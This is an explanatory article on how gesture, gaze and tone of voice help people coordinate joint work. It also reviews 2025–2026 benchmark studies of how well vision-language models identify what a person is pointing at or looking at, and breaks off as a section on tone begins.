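# Gesture, gaze and tone between people and AI systems in collaborative work

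## What do gesture, gaze and tone do when people work together?

People who work together coordinate through words and nonverbal signals, which are the gestures, looks, expressions, movements and tones that add information to the words. Psychologists and linguists have studied these signals for decades. The signals now matter to engineers too, because voice assistants, smart glasses, robots and on-screen characters help people with physical and office tasks, and someone must decide which signals these systems should read and which they should produce. The usual starting point is studies of human pairs, which show what a signal does for the work and which signals a pair can lose without much harm to it.

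For example, two people might be repairing a bicycle. Maria knows how to do it, and Tom is holding the tools. He looks over the bench and reaches for a small wrench. "Not that one, this one," Maria says, pointing at a larger wrench. Tom's hand stops, moves across and hovers over it. Maria nods. Tom says "mm-hm" and picks it up, and Maria goes on to the next step.

Maria's sentence would be useless over the telephone. "That" and "this" are deictic expressions, words that need a gesture, a look or a shared scene to have a definite meaning. Tom's reach shows which tool "that one" means, and Maria's finger shows which tool "this one" means. Her pointing works only because both of them are attending to the same bench and both know it, which psychologists call joint attention. Her stress on "that" and "this" marks the contrast between the two tools. Stress is part of prosody, or tone of voice,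 which covers the pitch, loudness, speed, rhythm and pausing of speech. Tom in effect asks a question by letting his hand hover, and Maria answers by nodding. His "mm-hm" is a backchannel, a short listener response that does not take over the turn.

Maria points so that Tom will see, but Tom reaches for the small wrench only because he wants it. His reach still shows Maria his mistake before he says anything. Much of what partners learn from each other comes from actions like this, which aren't meant to communicate. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) write in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* that such an action can serve as evidence of understanding between two people, provided that each is aware of what the other can see. If Maria were watching through a hidden camera, she would learn just as much about Tom's error, but he could not count on her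 knowing about it.

### How partners establish that they understand each other

The later experiments build on *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Partners begin a task with some common ground, which is the knowledge they know they share. They add to it by grounding, which means checking and showing that a partner has understood something well enough to go on. How much understanding is enough depends on the purpose. Maria might accept a grunt when she asks for a rag, but want much clearer evidence that Tom has understood before he touches the brake cable.

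In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, taken from a collection of recorded English conversations, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. "Have a car?" she replies. She answers "No" only after he says "Yeah." On Clark and Brennan's view, Alan had not yet succeeded in asking his question when he finished his sentence. He had completed the presentation phase, in which one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. The acceptance phase that follows ends only when the listener gives evidence of having understood and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough. A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice but miss the words, or may hear the words but not understand what the speaker meant. By repeating "have a car," Barbara shows Alan which part of his sentence caused the trouble.

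Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because if they took silence as a sign of understanding, they would often assume it with little reason. One form of evidence is an acknowledgment, such as "uh-huh" or a nod. Another is a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question. The most basic form is continued attention, which often shows in where the listener is looking. Clark and Brennan cite Charles Goodwin's observations of speakers who start a sentence, see that the listener is looking elsewhere, and begin the sentence again just as the listener turns towards them.

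Looks and actions also help the theory explain how exchanges end. If every "uh-huh" were a new utterance that needed its own "uh-huh" in reply, no exchange could ever end. A listener's steady gaze avoids this problem because it presents nothing new for the speaker to understand. A relevant next turn avoids it too, because the listener shows that the last matter is settled by moving straight on to the next.

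People regularly use pointing, pausing and pitch to check that they understand each other. When an experimenter asked one person about the colour of "this flower" in a photograph, the person pointed and asked whether he meant this one. An expert explaining how to assemble a pump named the spout, described it, and then stopped until the novice said "okay", since the rest of the instruction would have made no sense to someone holding the wrong part. Clark and Brennan report a count of sentences of this kind, in which the speaker names a thing first and sets it apart ("the small blue cap we talked about before?"). The listener gave some response after 29% of these phrases, and there was a pause after another 52% in which the listener could have nodded. Speakers also use rising pitch to check understanding. A speaker who describes an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?"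 is asking whether the description will do, although the words contain no question.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposes that people offer such rough descriptions because partners minimise their joint effort, counted from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Under an older principle, speakers were expected to produce a complete and clear utterance with no more effort than necessary. Under this newer principle of least collaborative effort, a half-finished phrase plus a nod can take a pair less effort than a perfect sentence would take the speaker alone. The principle also accounts for the speed of Maria's correction. "Not that one, this one" is a poor sentence, but because she can point at a shared bench, it takes about as little effort as any correction could.

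### What a medium adds or takes away

The easiest way for people to communicate depends on whether they can see and hear each other. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a communication medium may have and compare seven media. Of these, the telephone and the video call are the most similar to today's voice and video assistants.

| Property | Meaning | Media that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Partners share the same physical surroundings | Face to face |
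| Visibility | Partners can see each other | Face to face, video call |
| Audibility | Partners communicate by speaking | Face to face, video call, telephone, answering machine |
| Cotemporality | A message arrives at roughly the time its sender produces it | Face to face, video call, telephone, keyboard chat |
| Simultaneity | Both partners can send and receive at once | Face to face, video call, telephone |
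| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Face to face, video call, telephone, keyboard chat |
| Reviewability | The receiver can go back over a message | Keyboard chat, answering machine, e-mail, letter |
| Revisability | The sender can revise a message privately before sending it | E-mail, letter |

Visibility and copresence are easy to confuse. On a video call, two people may see each other's faces but not what the other person is looking at or doing, so neither learns much from the other's glance at a wrench.

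When a medium lacks a property that helps people communicate, it increases some of the eleven kinds of effort that Clark and Brennan call costs. Four of these bear most directly on gesture and tone. Showing or pointing at a thing is easy side by side and difficult or impossible at a distance. Responses are harder to time in a typed chat, where an "okay" that would confirm a particular word in speech may interrupt the other person. Changing speakers takes more work when there are fewer cues that a turn is ending, so people pack more into each turn. Delays also cause problems because listeners interpret them. A long pause in the middle of a turn can sound like the end of the turn, and a long gap before an answer can suggest that the partner has dropped out or has something unwelcome to say, although nobody notices such gaps in e-mail.

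Clark and Brennan predicted that people will use whichever methods of grounding take a pair the least effort in the medium they have. Their framework doesn't quantify this effort, so researchers needed experiments to find out whether a designer should point the camera at the face, the hands or the workbench.

### The view of the work and the view of the face

In *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks*, Kraut, Fussell and Siegel (2003) studied pairs in which a worker repaired a bicycle and a helper gave advice without touching anything. In the video condition, the worker wore a head-mounted camera that gave a remote helper roughly the view the worker was facing.

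In the first experiment, sixty students worked either alone or with remote help from one of two trained experts. Students with a helper finished a task in 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.5 minutes for those working alone, and earned 79% of the possible quality points, compared with 51%. But adding video to the audio improved neither speed nor quality.

Video did change the conversation. Workers described less of what they were doing when the helper could see it, and helpers offered more unsolicited advice, presumably because they could see a worker struggling or finishing a step. When a worker described the state of the bicycle, the helper responded with help 56% of the time with video and 42% without it, since many descriptions made without video served only to keep the helper informed. The observers who sorted these remarks in real time agreed only moderately, so the experiment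 could detect only large differences in talk.

The second experiment added a side-by-side condition, which the first lacked. Twenty-five workers each did three repairs with a helper: one side by side, one over video and one over sound alone. Pairs took about 9 minutes per task side by side and about 13 in both remote conditions. They averaged 80 utterances side by side, 123 over sound alone and 138 over video, though the difference between the two remote conditions was not statistically significant. *Coordination of communication* by Fussell, Kraut and Siegel (2000) had already reported some of the experiment's results.

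The transcripts suggest what the extra talk was for. When a worker standing next to the helper asked what the derailleur was, the helper could answer "this thing". With only an audio link, one helper had to describe two bolts and a clamp shaped like an elongated "c". Over video, workers did say "this one", after moving their heads to bring the part into the picture. Helpers rarely could, because they had no way to point. "If I could point to it, it's right there," one of them complained. Pairs also spent turns working out what the camera showed, with questions such as "Can you see the table?", and this used up the time saved by the workers' deictic expressions.

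This result does not show which difference slowed the remote pairs by four minutes, because working side by side restores the wide view, the helper's hands and both faces all at once. Kraut and colleagues doubt that the missing view of the face was responsible, since many earlier trials of face-to-face video had found no benefit. Gergle and colleagues likewise report that early theories held that seeing a partner's face was critical to coordination, but many experiments failed to support them. In one 1993 study that Kraut and colleagues review, people working on a shared object spent most of their time looking at the video of the object and little of it looking at faces.

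A view of the work therefore often helps more than a view of the face, at least when the task is about objects. This conclusion comes from comparing separate studies, since neither team tested a face camera against a workbench camera. Kraut and colleagues note an exception for people working in a second language, who do benefit from seeing the speaker. Tasks that depend on the partner's reactions, such as breaking bad news or calming someone down, could well be another.

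### Two uses of a shared view

Seeing the work can help a pair in two ways that are hard to tell apart. It supports grounding, because the partners can refer to things briefly and see whether an instruction was understood. It also supports awareness of the task state, or what is finished and what comes next. If Maria tells Tom to pick up the larger wrench and sees him do it, she learns both that he understood her and that the job has moved on.

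Gergle and colleagues tried to separate these uses with a puzzle on two computer screens. A helper saw the target pattern and told a worker in another room which four of eight coloured pieces to place, and where. The two could always talk, but the researchers varied the helper's view of the worker's screen.

When the helper had an immediate view, the 12 pairs in the first experiment solved a puzzle in about 51 seconds, compared with 75 seconds when the helper had no view. Delaying the picture by three seconds removed most of that gain, with pairs taking 69 seconds. In earlier work, the same team had found that communication broke down once the delay passed 950 milliseconds. The view helped most when the pieces were hard to describe. Compared with plain red or yellow pieces, tartan plaids slowed the pairs down badly when the helper had no view, but hardly at all when the helper had an immediate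 one.

The second experiment tested grounding with 32 pairs. The researchers sometimes rotated the helper's whole display, including the target pattern. The helper could still see whether the puzzle matched the target, and so remained aware of the task's progress, but "to the left of the red one" now meant different things on the two screens. Pairs took about 37 seconds with aligned views and 86 seconds with rotated ones. With rotated views, they used fewer spatial phrases such as "to the right of it" and instead used vague ones such as "move that around there". They did not talk more about whether a step was finished, which fits the idea that the rotation impaired only grounding.

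In the third experiment, 24 pairs took an average of 54.5 seconds when the helper saw all of the work area, 59.1 seconds when the helper saw a large part of it, 67.6 seconds with a view the size of a single piece, and 92.4 seconds with no view. The biggest gain came from adding the smallest view, which was enough to confirm that the worker had picked up the right piece. Wider views brought smaller gains. With the smallest view, pairs made more remarks such as "ok, done", but their use of spatial phrases did not change significantly, which is the opposite of the rotation result.

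The rotation experiment gives clearer evidence, because Gergle and colleagues concede that the small window may also have made it harder to agree on names for locations. If so, it disturbed grounding as well as awareness. The task is also stylised, with few possible instructions or moves. Even so, the pattern means in practice that two systems can both offer "video" but support quite different things, depending on the delay, angle and width of the picture.

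### How signals change when partners repeat a task

These studies all measured pairs at a task but did not examine how the pairs' signals developed. Partners who repeat a task develop conventions, and their messages become shorter and harder for an outsider to follow. *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (Maeda, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) tracked this process first in typed text and then in speech and gesture.

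The text study recruited 73 pairs online. An instructor saw a scene of two block towers and typed messages of up to 100 characters to a builder, who placed the blocks on a screen. The same three towers recurred across 12 trials, split into four rounds. Accuracy, measured as the overlap between the built and the intended shape on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.88 to 0.98, while the instructors used fewer words. They referred to single blocks less often (down from 7.3 to 3.6 times per trial) and to whole towers more often (up from 0.6 to 1.1). For example, "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" became "upside down U". Each pair settled on its own words, so vocabulary came to differ more between pairs. The researchers left out 24 pairs who built too inaccurately, reported confusion or were not fluent in English, so these figures describe only the 49 pairs for whom the task basically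 worked.

In the second study, 20 pairs worked in separate rooms at a laboratory, wearing headsets that overlay digital images on the real surroundings. One person in each pair, the instructor, saw a virtual tower of three LEGO blocks and recorded a message using speech and hand movements. The other, the builder, played it back, with the instructor's hands appearing over the real table, and built the tower. The instructor then received a photograph of the result. Because this setup excluded gaze, facial expression and live interruption, the researchers could measure what words and hand movements conveyed without them. The pairs also lacked the nods and murmurs that people ordinarily rely on to establish shared understanding.

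Builders still improved, getting the tower right 74% of the time in the first round and 98% in the fourth. Messages became shorter, with a fitted drop of about 25 words per round. The share of speaking time that instructors spent on whole towers rose from 12% to 27%. In the first round, instructors tended to explain the blocks and then name the shape ("C", "L", "cross") near the end of the message. In later rounds, they opened with the name.

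Instructors' gestures followed a different pattern. They traced or formed whole towers in the air from the first round on, and the split of their gesturing time between blocks and towers did not change significantly. However, the way they combined gesture and speech did change. When indicating where a whole tower should go, they used both words and gesture only 26% of the time at first, but far more often by the fourth round. Only position still varied from trial to trial, so they appear to have put the effort they saved on shape into emphasizing position. For single blocks, the trend was the opposite, towards saying "this way" with a hand movement, but it was not statistically significant.

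Instructors also differed in how they described where a block should go. Eight of the 20 moved towards vague words completed by gestures, while four moved towards words alone and eventually stopped gesturing. A human or machine partner that learned its habits from one group would misjudge the other.

### Two kinds of AI model

When someone says "put it this way" and shows the way with their hand, a transcript records the words but not the gesture that explains them. Two kinds of AI model can, in principle, take in what transcripts leave out.

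A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It divides each picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A language model within the system then processes those numbers along with the words of the request and generates an answer piece by piece. For example, it can answer the question "which wrench is she pointing at?" from a photograph of Maria's bench. With video, many systems pass the model only a sample of still frames, so they can miss a quick nod that happens between frames.

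A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and answers in audio without relying on a transcript. Many voice assistants instead use one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to read it aloud. In these assistants, the language model usually receives "this one" as the same two words whether the speaker stressed them, sighed them or raised the pitch to ask a question. A speech-to-speech model receives the sound itself, so prosody is available to it, but only testing can show whether a given model uses it.

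## Can machines tell what a person is pointing at or looking at?

Computers have been able to combine speech with pointing since 1980, when Richard Bolt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system called "Put-That-There". The user sat facing a wall-sized screen of coloured shapes and said "put that there", pointing at a shape on the word "that" and at an empty spot on the word "there". A magnetic sensor on the wrist measured the position and angle of the hand. The software recorded where on the screen the hand was pointing at each of those two words, then moved the shape. A cursor marked the spot the system had calculated, so users could correct their aim before they spoke.

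Bolt's computer had a sensor that measured the hand directly, and it had the exact position of every shape on the screen because it had drawn them. Smart glasses at Maria's bench would have only a flat picture from an ordinary camera, and software would have to work out from it which way the finger points and where the wrenches are.

### From a finger to an object

Pointing and looking both define a ray, a straight line that starts at the finger or the eye and runs into the scene. The target is usually the first object the ray meets. To find it, a system needs the ray's starting point and direction, and the three-dimensional positions of the objects. A single photograph gives none of these directly, since a small wrench nearby and a large one farther away can look the same size.

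If a system misjudges the direction in which a person is pointing or looking by an angle θ, it misses the target by the distance multiplied by tan θ, so the miss grows with distance. An error of 5 degrees produces a miss of about 9 cm at 1 metre and 26 cm at 3 metres. Tools on a workbench often lie closer together than that, so the system would pick the wrong one. The same error would do no harm if the person were pointing at one of two bicycles across the room. Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader has some idea of how crowded the scenes were.

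It isn't obvious which line a machine should follow to find what a person is pointing at. Oliver Herbort and Wilfried Kunde found in 2016 that people who point at something distant tend to place the fingertip on the line between their eye and the target, while onlookers tend to extend the line of the arm and finger. The two lines end in different places, so people misread each other's pointing too. In conversation they can usually correct the mistake with a few words, such as "the larger one".

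### Tests of pointing

In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test named EgoPoint-Bench from first-person pictures, like those taken by a camera in a pair of glasses. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is much the same here as a vision-language model.) Most of the pictures show simulated rooms. The software places a virtual person within about three metres of an object, turns the camera towards it and rotates a virtual hand until the index finger lines up with the object. It discards the picture if anything blocks a straight line from the fingertip to the object. The non-simulated pictures come from eight volunteers wearing smart glasses, who went to places such as shops, zoos and streets, pointed at things that interested them and named each one aloud.

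The questions vary in how explicitly they refer to the object, from "the object I am pointing at" to just "this". Some are about what the object is or what it is for, some are about text printed on it, and some contain a false premise that a good answer should reject. Three volunteers answered 1,000 of the questions and scored 95.9%. In results published in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.7%, the highest score for a model without special training, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant scored 59.3%. Random answers to the questions with fixed options would score 30.2%.

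The typical mistake is to describe something near the hand, or something striking elsewhere in the picture, instead of the thing the finger points at. Li, Gao and colleagues call this "referential hallucination". In one example, a user points at a white jacket hanging next to a brown one. Perspective makes the finger look closer to the brown jacket, and the models answered about that one. The researchers sorted 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B by cause. The most common causes were picking an object right beside the finger and ignoring the gesture altogether. Finding the right object but answering the question wrongly was less common.

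Gemini 3 Flash scored 72% on real pictures and 57% on simulated ones. The volunteers had chosen things that interested them, which may often stand out anyway, whereas the simulation picks its targets from whatever is in the room. If so, the higher score partly reflects the model's ability to notice conspicuous objects.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, raised the open models' scores by 15 to 25 points, using only simulated pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 58.2% to 77.8% overall, but it reached only 72.0% on real pictures, the same score as Gemini 3 Pro without fine-tuning. Its biggest gain on real pictures was on questions with a false premise (from 53% to 89%), where noticing the false premise may matter more than following the finger. The simulated camera also always roughly faces the target, so a model could learn to favour the middle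 of the picture, which would help less on a real street.

*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) uses short videos, which show the hand movement that a still picture leaves out. People recorded them with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses at home, at work and outdoors. The test, EgoPointVQA, has 672 multiple-choice questions about 300 videos. GPT-5 identified the object the wearer pointed at 75.6% of the time, but was right only 53.6% of the time when the questions depended on the order in which the wearer had pointed at several things. It averaged 62.6% over all question types, compared with 67.5% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 26.2% for random answers.

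Choi and colleagues then gave some models a direct description of the hand. In each video frame, a separate program estimates the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand. A small network converts these 63 coordinates into a token, the same form of input the model uses for words and image patches, and the token goes next to the frame it describes. If the program's confidence that it has found a hand is too low, the frame gets no hand token.

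The hand tokens improved accuracy more than the extra training did. InternVL3-8B, an open model, identified the object 66.1% of the time at first, 68.5% after fine-tuning on pointing videos, and 75.0% after fine-tuning with the tokens. Supplying the coordinates as text barely helped, and drawing the points onto the video lowered accuracy to 57.1%, so the benefit depended on how the model received the coordinates. Even the best version, a 14-billion-parameter model with hand tokens, averaged 68.1% over all question types, hardly more than the larger Qwen3-VL-32B achieved without them.

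Movement seems to matter too. InternVL3-8B identified the object 61.3% of the time when the researchers gave it only the clearest frame of each gesture, picked by hand. It did better (66.1%) with 32 evenly spaced frames, though most of them presumably showed the gesture less well.

In *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around the object instead of answering a question about it, which is harder to get right by luck. Their dataset, EgoPoint-Ground, has 15,338 pictures. About 6,000 are real pictures from smart glasses, and the rest are composites or AI-generated. The model receives the picture, the position of the hand and a vague phrase such as "this boy". An answer counts as correct if the overlap between the drawn box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. On the real pictures, people were correct 91.8% of the time, compared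 with 70.1% for the best general model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

The team also measured how much the models gained from each clue. With only the picture, which shows the hand, Qwen3-VL-4B found the target 56.6% of the time. Adding the phrase raised this by 11.8 points, but adding the hand's exact position raised it by only 4.6. Of eleven models, seven gained fewer than five points from the hand's position and one lost eight. People given only the pointing succeeded 91.6% of the time. Nearly half the targets in the collection are people, so a model could often do well by boxing the person in view without using the finger.

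Li, Liu and colleagues made Qwen3-VL more accurate by having it reason in steps. The model first states which way the hand points, then traces a line from the hand and lists the objects on it, and finally checks each object against the phrase. This raised accuracy on real pictures to 81.8%. In the pointing-only test, however, the same procedure beat the best general model by only 2.7 points. The steps apparently help most when there are words to check the objects against.

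### Heads and eyes

Gaze is harder to read from a picture than pointing, because the eyes may take up only a few dozen pixels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, kept the task simple. They photographed a person sitting alone at a table with two to four objects and asked which object the person was looking at. The possible answers were the names of the objects.

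The researchers first tested 111 models on 900 photographs, and 94 of the models did no better than chance. They then took 1,360 new photographs for the main study, which they published in June 2025 and later revised to include newer models. The table gives results for photographs in which the person turned their head as felt natural. The human scores come from 59 people who saw the first set of photographs, and the other scores come from the main set, which the researchers consider about equally hard. Gaze-LLE is a specialised model trained only to locate what people look at.

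| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models relied on head direction or eye direction. In some photographs, the man at the table turned his head and eyes to the same object. He then kept his head still and looked at each of the other objects in turn. Only his eyes differ between these photographs, so a model that relies on eye direction should change its answer from one to the next.

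GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B mostly failed to tell what a man was looking at. When his head and eyes pointed in different directions and the table held at least three objects, both models chose the object in front of his head more often than the one he was looking at. Their answers also did not shift measurably as his eyes moved farther away from the direction of his head. GPT-4o and some other models took a little account of his eyes, but the direction of his head still biased their answers towards the wrong object.

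The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Blurry pictures can't explain the result, because people saw the photographs at the same low resolution and sharper versions did not help GPT-5.2. The models were also using the picture, since they made larger errors when the objects stood closer together. Detailed instructions on how to solve the task made almost no difference. However, the models also did worse than people when head and eyes pointed the same way, so besides relying on head direction, they are not very good at judging it.

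Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because few pictures clearly show eyes pointing in a different direction from the head. To test this, they fine-tuned Gaze-LLE on 70% of their own photographs and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% when the head and eyes pointed in different directions, and from 62.8% to 70.0% when they pointed in the same direction.

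This only weakly supports the explanation. Gaze-LLE is a specialised gaze model, so a general vision-language model might respond differently to the same training. The test photographs also showed the same few people and objects as the training photographs, because the researchers split the collection at random. The 34.2% result is only just above chance, although the model had learned its training photographs almost perfectly.

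### Gaze in everyday pictures

Other researchers have used pictures of ordinary life, with people cooking, playing or talking to each other. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, May 2026) compares general and specialised models on such pictures, using a test called EyeVLM. A model receives the position of one person's head and must mark the point that person is looking at. The score is the average distance between the model's point and the one human annotators chose, where 1 is the full width or height of the picture.

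On 1,000 pictures, the best specialised model was off by 0.096, or about a tenth of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 0.131 and ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking by 0.164. Measured as an angle within the picture, the three models' errors were 11, 16 and 22 degrees. Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on gaze examples cut its error from 0.211 to 0.107, close to that of the specialised model. On the full set of test pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's error was 0.332 when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and 0.215 when the prompt added two worked examples that reasoned from the head and eyes to the possible targets.

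The gap was much smaller when the question was about a relationship between two people. Performance was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The specialised model scored 0.90 on whether two people were looking at each other, compared with 0.88 for ChatGPT-5.4-Thinking and 0.85 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On whether they were looking at the same thing, the specialised model scored 0.82, compared with 0.72 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for Gemini.

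Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues suggest that general models do better here because they have learned a lot about social situations and need less exact geometry. Another reason could be that people who make eye contact usually turn their heads towards each other, so a model can get the answer right without reading the eyes. Either way, an assistant could be fairly good at noticing that Tom and Maria are looking at each other but poor at telling which wrench Tom is looking at.

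*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, December 2025) reports a similar result from a different comparison. The researchers fine-tuned a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on several hundred thousand questions about gaze, and did not test specialised gaze models. The fine-tuned model chose the correct one of eight gaze directions 85% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Claude 4 Opus and 44% for GPT-5. Its average distance from the target was 0.063, less than half that of the best commercial model. The researchers used another Qwen model to write the descriptions in their questions and answers, which may have given their model an advantage on questions about what the target was. This matters less for the direction and distance results, which are based on human annotations.

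### A shortcut that usually works

The pointing and gaze studies found much the same weakness. A model can often find the target by choosing whatever is near the hand or in front of the head, because people often point at things close by and usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at. A model that learns from ordinary pictures can therefore get good results from these shortcuts without learning to follow the direction of the finger or eyes. The weakness shows only when that direction leads to a different target from the one the shortcut picks.

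A model can score well on everyday pictures and still misjudge gaze when a person's eyes and head point in different directions. Gaze-LLE reached about human level on GazeFollow, a standard collection of everyday pictures, but it was right only 15.7% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' photographs, in which the head faced one object and the eyes another.

Models that analyse video of people's hands seem to have a related weakness. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026), a survey of models for first-person video, describes a test in which a model must choose the right caption from several that differ by one word. One model, LaViLa, scored 74% when that word was a noun but only 47% when it was a verb. It was much better at recognising an object in someone's hand, such as a cup, than at identifying what the person was doing with it.

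How much this matters in practice depends on how often the cues conflict, and nobody seems to have measured that. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their photographs are artificial and that they don't know how often the head and eyes point in different directions in daily life. They argue that small differences are probably common, because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head. Conflicting cues are likely at a workbench, where Tom can look from one wrench to the next without moving his head, and Maria may have to point past three tools at the one she means.

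A system that can't identify the target could still ask, as Barbara did when she replied "Have a car?", but it first has to recognise that the question is unclear. In Wang, Cui and colleagues' test, some questions described a person in a way that fitted several people in the picture, or nobody. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus each had an F1 score of about 0.69 at recognising such questions, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. This looks like one of the easier skills to teach, and it is useful because answering a short question would take Maria much less effort than dealing with the wrong wrench.

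### Models from the second half of 2026

Specialised models have improved quickly. *PAGE* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a gaze model that uses a close-up of the head as well as the whole scene. Versions of the model identified the right object up to 76.3% of the time in the table photographs from the head-direction study, without any training on them, compared with 45.4% for Gaze-LLE. The model also did better than people on seven of nine measures from three standard collections of everyday pictures and videos.

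In GazeFollow, about ten people marked where they thought the person in each test picture was looking, and the human score measures how far one person's mark tends to be from the others. A model that beats this score is closer to the consensus than a typical individual, but the consensus may be wrong about where the person was looking. On the two other collections, people placed the target more accurately than the specialised model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only general model in the comparison, was less accurate than both, with an error of 0.128 on GazeFollow against 0.096 for people and 0.080 for the specialised model.

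The broadest recent comparison is from November 2026. *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 general models on about 8,000 questions about gaze, half of them multiple-choice. The team also trained a small model, also called LookAnything, based on the open model Qwen3-VL-2B. The table shows results for four of the general models and for LookAnything. The first column is the average score across all the multiple-choice questions. The last column is the distance between the point a model marks and the true target, so lower is better.

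| Model | All multiple-choice | What the person is looking at | Direction of gaze | Eye contact with the camera wearer | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 53% | 58% | 73% | 0.189 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 58% | 73% | 80% | 0.194 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 61% | 79% | 84% | 0.131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 51% | 57% | 82% | 0.176 |
| LookAnything | 85% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0.094 |

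For gaze, the gap has narrowed but not closed. Google's newer models do clearly better than its older ones on the multiple-choice questions, and the best general model has almost caught up on eye contact with the camera wearer. All 33 general models are still worse than LookAnything at locating the target. Size does not explain the difference, since LookAnything is far smaller than most of them and was off by 0.387 before its gaze training.

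LookAnything had an advantage because its training pictures came largely from the same collections as the test pictures. But it did better than earlier specialised models on two collections outside its training data, one of them from operating rooms. The models also differed a lot in how well they declined to answer when a description fitted more than one person. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.62 out of 1 on this, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.05.

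These results don't show whether the newer general models have learned to judge gaze from the eyes, because Tang and colleagues took their pictures from existing collections, mostly of everyday scenes, where following the head usually gives the right answer. Finding out would require testing the latest models on photographs in which the head and eyes point in different directions.

The three pointing tests are older, dating from March and April 2026, and cover models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer ones have since replaced. Given the progress on gaze, current models may well do better, but these tests can't show by how much.

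### Looking at something and attending to it

Even a perfect estimate of where a person's eyes are pointing would not reveal what they are paying attention to. People can look straight at something without noticing it. In a 2013 experiment, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. Twenty did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it. Psychologists have also known for decades that people can attend to something at the edge of their vision while keeping their eyes on something else.

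Human partners face the same uncertainty, but they have more evidence to use. Tom's gaze on the larger wrench is weak evidence that he has understood Maria, and his hand moving towards it is much stronger. Joint attention also requires two people to be aware of each other's attention. When EyeVLM labels them as sharing attention, it means only that they are looking at the same target. Similarly, a program that tracks a driver's eyes can detect that the driver is facing the road, but not that the driver has seen a cyclist.

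Gaze is also a poor guide to what people want. The eyes move several times a second, often to things unrelated to the next action. If a system treated every look as a command, the user would keep triggering actions by accident. Designers of eye-controlled interfaces call this the "Midas touch" problem, after the king who turned everything he touched into gold.

### Measuring the eyes directly

Eye trackers in headsets or glasses avoid the difficulty of reading eyes from a distant picture because their cameras are only a few centimetres from the eye. Small infrared lights shine on the eye, and the cameras record the pupil and the reflections on the eye's surface. The wearer first looks at a few known points so that the software can learn how that person's eyes appear in each direction. The software can then convert each new image of the eye into a ray and use the headset's position and a three-dimensional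 map of the surroundings to find the object that the ray hits. This is close to Bolt's arrangement, which also had a sensor on the body and a scene that the computer had already measured.

Trackers also have errors, but smaller ones. Microsoft gives an accuracy of about 1.5 degrees for its HoloLens 2 headset, or less than 3 cm at 1 metre and about 8 cm at 3 metres. That would usually be enough to tell which of two wrenches on a bench a person is looking at, though perhaps not which of two screws.

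Apple's Vision Pro headset avoids acting on accidental looks by requiring the user to tap finger and thumb together to select the item they are looking at. Voice assistants can use speech instead of a tap. GazePointAR, an assistant for augmented-reality headsets that Jaewook Lee and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the wearer's gaze and pointing to work out what a word such as "this" refers to. The spoken question indicates when a look matters, much as the word "that" did in the 1980 system.

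Many smart glasses have only an outward-facing camera. Its picture shows which way the wearer's head is turned and sometimes a hand, but not the eyes. An assistant in such glasses is in much the same position as the remote helpers in Kraut and colleagues' bicycle experiments, who saw roughly what the worker was facing but not where the worker was looking. Pointing is therefore the better signal for these devices, despite the errors in the pointing tests.

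An eye tracker also covers only the person who wears it. If Maria has a tracking headset and Tom does not, her assistant can follow her gaze closely but must estimate his from a picture of his face. A robot across the bench would have to estimate both people's gaze this way. In a fixed setting, a cheaper option is to train a camera-based model for that place. Ye and colleagues did so for people at a computer screen. At first, their model predicted that everyone was looking at the middle of the screen. After they added 20,000 pictures of 21 computer users to its training data, its error on three new users fell by 45%.

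## Can machines hear tone of voice?

Tone of voice is easier to capture than gaze because an ordinary microphone picks up most of what a human listener hears. Whether an AI system can detect tone therefore depends mainly on what it does with the recording.

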